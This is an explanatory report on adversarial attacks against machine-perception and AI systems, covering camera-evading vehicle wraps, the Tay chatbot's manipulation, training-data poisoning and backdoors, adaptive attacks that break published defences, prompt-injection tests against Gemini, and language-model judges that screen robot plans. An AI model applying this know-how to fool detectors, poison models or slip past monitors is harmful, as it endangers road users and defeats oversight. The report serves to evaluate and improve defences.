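On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen tested whether a patterned vinyl wrap on a car could interfere with a camera. Someone drove the wrapped car, a 2009 Toyota Yaris, past a camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car.

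This was a single public demonstration rather than an attack that investigators discovered, and the video had not come out when Carscoops described it. Neither Carscoops nor TechSpot mentions a run past the same camera without the wrap, which would show whether the camera normally recognised that car from that angle. The earlier tests of altered road signs on four commercial cars are another reason for caution, because attacks that looked strong on public detectors mostly failed on the cars.

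Swearingen had run about 31 million tests over roughly a year. TechSpot reports that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, though not necessarily with a single pattern. He told Fast Company Middle East that he was still looking for a pattern that works across many models, because one that beats a single model often fails against several others.

The demonstration is still the closest example in recent public reporting of an adversarial pattern working on someone else's camera. If the wrap works reliably, it would most likely cause an entry to be missing from a search of licence-plate records. The camera would not steer or brake anything. There is much stronger evidence that the cone protests affected a machine's actions, and the activists did not need to run tests on detectors. But a cone can only stop a taxi. A driver who wants to avoid automated tracking has to keep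 driving, and so has a reason to use a pattern.

### Tay, and the lack of confirmed poisoning cases

The best-known public example of a system that learned from hostile input is Tay, a text chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and that learned from its conversations. CNN (2016) reports that within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said that it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and expected it to improve through wider contact with the public. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some members of the public.

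Not all of those posts are evidence of learning. Users found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", which a program can do without any change to its model. CNN's account doesn't include how many of the offensive messages came from repetition. The incident shows that strangers will feed hostile material to a system that learns in public, even without a financial motive, but it is weak evidence of how much such material changes a model. The attack was also fast and obvious, unlike gradual poisoning.

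No one has publicly confirmed that an attacker has poisoned the training data of a deployed vision-based agent. There also seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using an adversarial patch or a laser to crash a driverless car.

### Easier methods or unnoticed attacks?

One explanation, which the fraud cases support well, is that attackers don't need anything so complicated. Defeating a face check in the Shanghai case cost 25 to 300 yuan per job. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at the Chinese security company RealAI, told Lan that criminals mostly presented fake faces to liveness checks, though he considered adversarial examples a growing threat. His company had an interest in the subject, having unlocked 19 phones with specially patterned glasses. Five years later, sellers offer ready-made tools for the simpler method. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric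 checks* cites an MIT Technology Review investigation of 22 public channels and groups, where the goods for sale included stolen face data and software that inserts false video.

The other explanation is that some attacks look like ordinary failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 595* describes a group of Cruise cars that stopped on a busy San Francisco street and caused a traffic jam. The reported cause was a poor wireless connection near a festival. To a passer-by, they would have looked much like cars disabled on purpose. A pattern that hides a car from a camera is even harder to notice, because the system gives no alert about a car it has failed to classify. A backdoor can also pass every normal accuracy test. In the Spanish case, a software glitch exposed the alleged fraud by briefly showing the suspect's real face.

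A simple calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed cases may mean. Suppose attacks cause a fraction *p* of all failures, and investigators recognise an attack with probability *d* when there is one. The chance of finding no attacks in *n* independent failures is

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

If investigators always recognise an attack and find none among 1,000 failures, attacks are unlikely to cause more than about 0.3% of failures. At any higher rate, the chance of finding none would be below 5%. If investigators recognise only one attack in 20, the same result is compatible with attacks causing up to about 6% of failures.

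Attackers' preference for easier methods probably explains most of the lack of recorded cases involving face checks. Police have uncovered many frauds against these checks, and the methods they describe are cheap and simple. There are also cheap, simple ways to stop a driverless taxi. For poisoning, and for patterns that hide something from a camera, the lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful attack may leave nothing unusual to report.

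The databases also include entries for attacks that no criminal carried out. One camera-injection case in ATLAS came from testers at iProov (2025), the identity-verification company that contributed it. In PromptRiskDB's published copy of ATLAS data, an entry labelled "incident" describes a deepfake tool on sale and what a buyer could do with it. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

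### What incident reports would need to contain

A description of what a car did is rarely enough to identify an attack. An incident report would also need the original camera images and LiDAR data from before the failure, because a list of detected objects repeats any error the detector made. It would need the output of each later stage, the software version and any disagreement between sensors. Investigators should photograph signs, road markings and nearby screens quickly, since someone can peel off a sticker and a projected image leaves no trace.

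With those records, engineers could digitally remove the suspicious object from the images and run them through the same software again. If the error disappears, the object probably contributed to it. They would then need to know how often the system fails at that place on ordinary days, and whether the object was a deliberate pattern or just graffiti. For a laser or radio signal, they would need to look for different evidence, such as LiDAR returns that don't match the camera images.

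To investigate poisoning, a company would need a record of which data went into each version of the model and who supplied them. It should also keep the old versions. If one version handles the recorded scene correctly and the next does not, engineers can examine the data added in between. A change that builds up over many updates would require comparing a longer series of versions.

Reports of face-check fraud should state whether the phone's camera started, whether a person or a program approved the request, and how many attempts failed. The original video also matters, because an employee who sees only "identity confirmed" cannot tell a customer's face from a recording.

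## Tests of defences

Incident records rarely show whether an attack caused a failure, so most evidence about defences comes from researchers who attack a system they have tried to protect. Some defences change the model, some compare its output with independent information, and others limit what the agent can do when the model is wrong.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that make a model's average loss small on unaltered images. Adversarial training aims for a small loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

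minimise over θ the average of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

At each step, the developer attacks the current model, then updates θ so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. The developer can only approximate the maximum, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will resist untried attacks. Training also protects mainly against the kinds of change it included. A model that has learned to ignore faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when a bold patch covers one corner.

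*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages for three of the four groups. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when a standard set of attacks is used against it.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
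|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly labelled 99.5% of unaltered images, so the robust one made about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Even if the ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, it would make fewer mistakes overall as long as attackers altered less than about 7% of the images. A developer might still prefer the robust model, since one mistake that an attacker chooses can do more harm than many random ones.

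Training against larger changes lowers ordinary accuracy further. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), letting the simulated attacker make larger changes reduced one method's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its accuracy under attack rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

Average robustness scores can also hide weaknesses. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set, then looks for small changes that make the model return their original labels. Three training methods had similar average robustness but differed markedly on this test.

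### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied one such defence, PatchCleanser, to German road signs. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with blank squares and checks whether this changes the label.

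The squares are large enough that at least one of their 36 possible positions completely hides any permitted patch. The classifier labels the picture with the square in each position. If the labels disagree, the defence tests each masked picture whose label is in the minority by adding a second square. To certify a test image, the researchers try all 666 combinations of one or two squares on the unaltered picture. If every combination gives the correct label, no permitted patch on that picture can make the defence return the wrong label.

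Suppose a patch produces a wrong label while one square is in place. Adding a second square that hides the patch removes the attacker's influence, and the label must then be correct because the researchers have already checked that pair of squares. The defence rejects the wrong label because it changes when the second square is added. If the first square already hides the patch, the label stays correct wherever the second one goes.

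Saxena and colleagues allowed a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture, which would be about 9 cm across on a 60 cm wide sign that fills the picture. With a normally trained network, the defence certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test images, because the blank squares often hid the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80. Training the network on partly covered signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on unaltered signs was then 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without the defence.

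The defended network also labelled 85.7% of signs correctly under a digital attack. The researchers had designed that attack against the undefended network, so the figure may be too favourable. Certified accuracy has to hold against every permitted patch, and as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, it can never exceed accuracy under a particular attack. A better attack can't lower it, because the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes of patch certificates in general.

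The guarantee holds only within the stated limits, so it doesn't cover a larger patch, two separate patches or the 2018 poster, which altered the whole face of the sign. *CertMask* (2025) uses similar limits, with square patches covering 1% to 3% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. Certifying a sign requires its correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have, so it can't determine whether a particular sign belongs to the certified 60%. The defence may have to run the network hundreds of times for a single picture.

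A robot's movements are harder to certify because covering part of the view usually changes the planned movement a little, even without an attack. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore measure how much each pair of squares changes the movement in normal runs. During a task, the defence looks for a square *i* such that, for every second square *j*,

*d*(*Aᵢⱼ*, *Aᵢ*) ≤ τ*Qᵢⱼ* (leaving out a tiny constant).

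Here *Aᵢ* is the movement planned with one square in place, *Aᵢⱼ* is the movement planned with both, *d* is the difference between them, *Qᵢⱼ* is the normal difference for that pair, and τ is a tolerance. One of the second squares must hide the patch, so an accepted movement is close to one that the attacker could not influence. If every decision in a run passes, the certificate covers the whole run, even if the patch moves.

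The certificate doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes its task, because the model may plan badly with part of its view covered. It holds only if the patch stays below a maximum size in each protected camera view, and the patch will look larger as a camera on the robot's wrist approaches it. If no movement passes the check, the defence returns the least inconsistent one without a certificate. A designer could make the robot stop instead, but it would then sometimes stop when nobody was attacking it. Lu and colleagues set τ by choosing what share of normal runs may fail the check.

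### Attackers who know about the defence

Most defences have no proof that they work, and a poor test can make them look more effective than they are. Many attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to the input. If the defence adds randomness or distorts the gradient, this search fails even though harmful changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may still find them.

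Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a defence that processes each image at several resolutions with random noise and combines predictions from different layers of the network. With changes of at most 8/255, a standard attack suite reduced its accuracy to about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adaptive attacks using only techniques already published by others reduced it to 11% and 14%.

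The first version of that evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the rules allowed. One of the people who had proposed the defence found it. In the corrected results, the defence is still much weaker than it had seemed, but the bug shows that attacks need checking too.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one research team tested 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them with adaptive attacks. Standard attacks can make a defence appear stronger than it is because they stop too early. Some defences add spare labels to absorb an attack. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), a standard attack on such a defence stops at any change of label, even a harmless one, without searching for the changes that would do real damage.

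Defences against patches meant to fool object detectors have the same problem. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 of them with 94,000 images of such patches. Average precision for detecting people, a score that combines missed people and false detections, was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best one, NutNet. Another defence reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car. Adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the existing defences, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well.

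Tests of defences against prompt injection show a similar pattern. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares ordinary and adaptive versions of three attacks on eight defences. The adaptive version did at least as well as the ordinary one in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence had misled the search. A tester should therefore try both versions and report the stronger one.

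### Several sensors, one object

A second sensor helps if an attack on the first leaves it alone. The chance that both miss an obstacle is

P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera has missed).

If a camera and a LiDAR sensor each miss an object 30% of the time and the misses are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. The attacker also seems to need two methods, because a sticker changes colours without changing the shape that LiDAR measures. But if one cause produces both misses, the second sensor may miss almost every time the first does, and the chance that both miss stays near 30%.

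Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both kinds of perception at once by changing an object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the LiDAR points. Knowing the internals of both perception models, they designed a traffic cone with a slightly deformed surface that made it look worn. In a simulator, a car running the driving software Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. Both models missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion software received no conflicting detections.

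The physical tests were more limited, and in none of them did a real self-driving car drive towards the object. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. The objects succeeded about 75% of the time on average against fusion software they had not been designed for, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know the exact system.

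The best defence that Cao and colleagues tried, a form of smoothing, reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting normal detection. They note that adaptive attacks can bypass this kind of smoothing. They also suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but did not test these additions. Khan and colleagues found that few studies attack sensor fusion, and say the research lacks defences that account for consistency between sensors.

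The rule for handling disagreement between sensors also determines which attacks are easy. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true. The best second source is one the attacker can't reach, like the GPS route that kept simulated cars in their lanes.

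### Consistency over time and physical plausibility

Comparing successive frames can remove brief errors but not lasting ones, such as the shift caused by a film over the camera lens. A car that stores the signs it detects can also retain a false one.

Other checks use physics. A solid object blocks laser light and leaves an empty shadow behind it in the point cloud, so a shadow with no detected object in front of it may reveal a hidden one. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a check of this kind against attacks that hide a car by placing objects on or around it. The check found the hidden car in 83% of frames but took 17 to 18 seconds per frame, during which a car moving at 60 km/h travels nearly 300 m.

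Their own defence starts when the point cloud contains a cluster in front of the car but the detector reports no vehicle there. A generative model estimates where the surface of a hidden vehicle would be. The software removes points too far from that surface, then runs the detector again. At distances of 10 to 50 m, the detector found the hidden car in 88% to 95% of attacked frames with the defence, compared with an average of 11% to 26% without it. Processing took less than 0.06 seconds per frame, or 0.12 seconds on a smaller computer of the kind a vehicle might carry. A car at 60 km/h travels about a metre in 0.06 seconds.

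It also worked against a type of attack absent from its training data, with detection rates of 87% to 92%. In road tests with a LiDAR mounted on a vehicle, the rates were 87% to 93% for a parked saloon car and 80% for a van. These tests measured detection, and the software did not drive. The attacks followed their original designs and were not adapted to evade the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. A laser attack that removes the points might leave no cluster to trigger the check.

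### Screening training data

The records of training data that help investigators trace poisoning can also limit its damage. A developer can use them to remove everything from a suspect supplier, though they don't show whether a given example is harmful. When developers download images from a list of web addresses, the list can include a hash of each one, a short code computed from the original file. If someone buys an expired domain and replaces an image, the hash no longer matches. An image that was already poisoned when the list appeared would still match its hash.

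Screening looks for examples that are unusual or wrongly labelled. It could catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit", or a robot recording that doesn't match its instruction, but gradual poisoning is designed to get past screening.

Held-out reference data are better for detecting slow drift, if the attacker can't alter them and the developer keeps comparing new versions of the model with an old one. Suppose a robot should stop 100 mm from an object and poisoning shifts that distance by 2 mm per update. An alarm that allows a 10 mm difference never goes off if it compares each version with the previous one, but if it compares each version with the original, it goes off at the sixth update, when the shift is 12 mm.

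This works only if the reference tests cover the behaviour that is changing. They would probably miss a backdoor, as ordinary accuracy tests do. Legitimate learning also changes a model, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. The face-lock detector that measured the direction of successive updates could detect drift early without a fixed reference, but it worked less well when owners put on sunglasses.

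Backdoor detection examines the finished model, so in principle the speed of the poisoning doesn't matter. One method, which NIST's taxonomy calls trigger reconstruction, searches for the smallest change that makes the model give a particular label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. Other methods look for neurons that respond only to unusual inputs, as some did in the poisoned road-sign networks of 2017. It is less clear how to apply trigger reconstruction to a robot arm, because its output is a long series of movements and there is no short list of labels to try.

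### Limits on what the machine can do

Some safeguards are meant to limit harm when the model is wrong. One is driving more slowly, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 20 m to stop from 60 km/h needs about 5 m from 30 km/h with the same brakes. If a hidden pedestrian becomes visible at 20 m, the slower car has about 15 m in which to react before it must brake.

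A robot can limit its force using sensors in its joints, which an altered picture can't affect. This reduces the harm from a collision but does little to prevent harm from gentle movements, such as pouring bleach into a cup.

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* combines a language model that reviews a robot's plans with a mathematical limit called a control barrier function. Let *h* be a safety margin, for example the distance between the arm and a person minus half a metre. The controller then allows only movements for which

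d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when the margin is 0.5 m, but only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m. At zero it may not approach at all. The guarantee depends on the measured distance. If an attack makes the camera system place the person a metre too far away, the controller will enforce the wrong margin correctly.

The RoboSpoof researchers want robots to stop when their view is poor, but stopping is safer for a robot arm on a bench than for a car on a motorway. Confirmation steps protect users of screen agents only if they read the requests, and users who must approve every click may stop reading them.

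*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a robot's plan for danger before the robot moves. It comes from the Binghamton team that built the backdoored robot planner. A language model judges each step of the plan while the system tracks what earlier steps changed. Without this record, pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and later serving coffee in it may each look harmless.

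The researchers inserted harmful actions into ordinary household plans and tested six language models as judges. They measured recall, the share of harmful plans that a judge caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. When a judge read the whole plan at once, precision was at least 90% for all six models, but recall ranged from 51% to 96%. Step-by-step checking considerably improved recall for the three weakest judges. It did not help the other three:

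| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

These judges often treated odd or wasteful actions as malicious, such as walking towards a rubbish bin or throwing away clean towels. The models are no longer among the best, so newer ones may do better.

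PROTEA assumes that the robot's description of its surroundings is correct. If a false label makes the camera system report a bottle of bleach as juice, the plan to serve it looks harmless. The check is therefore better suited to detecting a poisoned planner than an attack on the camera system.

### The cost of false alarms

Harmful plans are probably much rarer in a home than in a test set. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of harmful plans but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and a user who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

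A car makes such judgements many times a second. At ten a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. In simulations by Yan Zhang and colleagues, the LiDAR defence reported a vehicle that wasn't there in up to 2.1% of frames, with the highest rate for a bus shelter. At ten frames a second, that would be about one false report every five seconds while the shelter was in view. Requiring three reports in a row would remove many of these, but would take about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 5 m.

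Needless braking is also a hazard. Cao and colleagues point out that a car that makes an emergency stop can still be hit from behind. Anyone who learns what sets off the alarm can use it to stop the car, much as protesters stopped cars with traffic cones. A car could respond to a doubtful alarm by slowing down and leaving more room, and brake hard only when another source confirms the danger. That makes a false alarm less dangerous but leaves less time to react when the danger is real.

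### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. Manufacturers must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether their protections work. They must also monitor attacks after the vehicles go on sale. The regulation lists sensor interference as a threat, but it doesn't mention adversarial patches or poisoned training data, or set a minimum detection rate under attack.

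ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to do this work. Manufacturers and suppliers identify threats, estimate how feasible and harmful each would be, decide how to treat the risk, and verify the result. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies. It is voluntary, but manufacturers can use it to help show that they comply with Regulation 155.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary. It comes closest to this report's subject because it covers adversarial images, poisoning and backdoors, and says that new defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. But it is a guide to terms and methods, and sets no pass mark or procedure for approving a product.

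None of the three specifically requires a test in which an informed attacker tries to make a complete vehicle or robot act wrongly. Regulation 155 could lead to such a test if a manufacturer's own risk assessment ranked the attack highly. A manufacturer that judged attacks with altered signs too difficult or too unlikely to matter could probably satisfy the regulation without testing them. Neither vehicle document covers drones, robot arms or screen agents.
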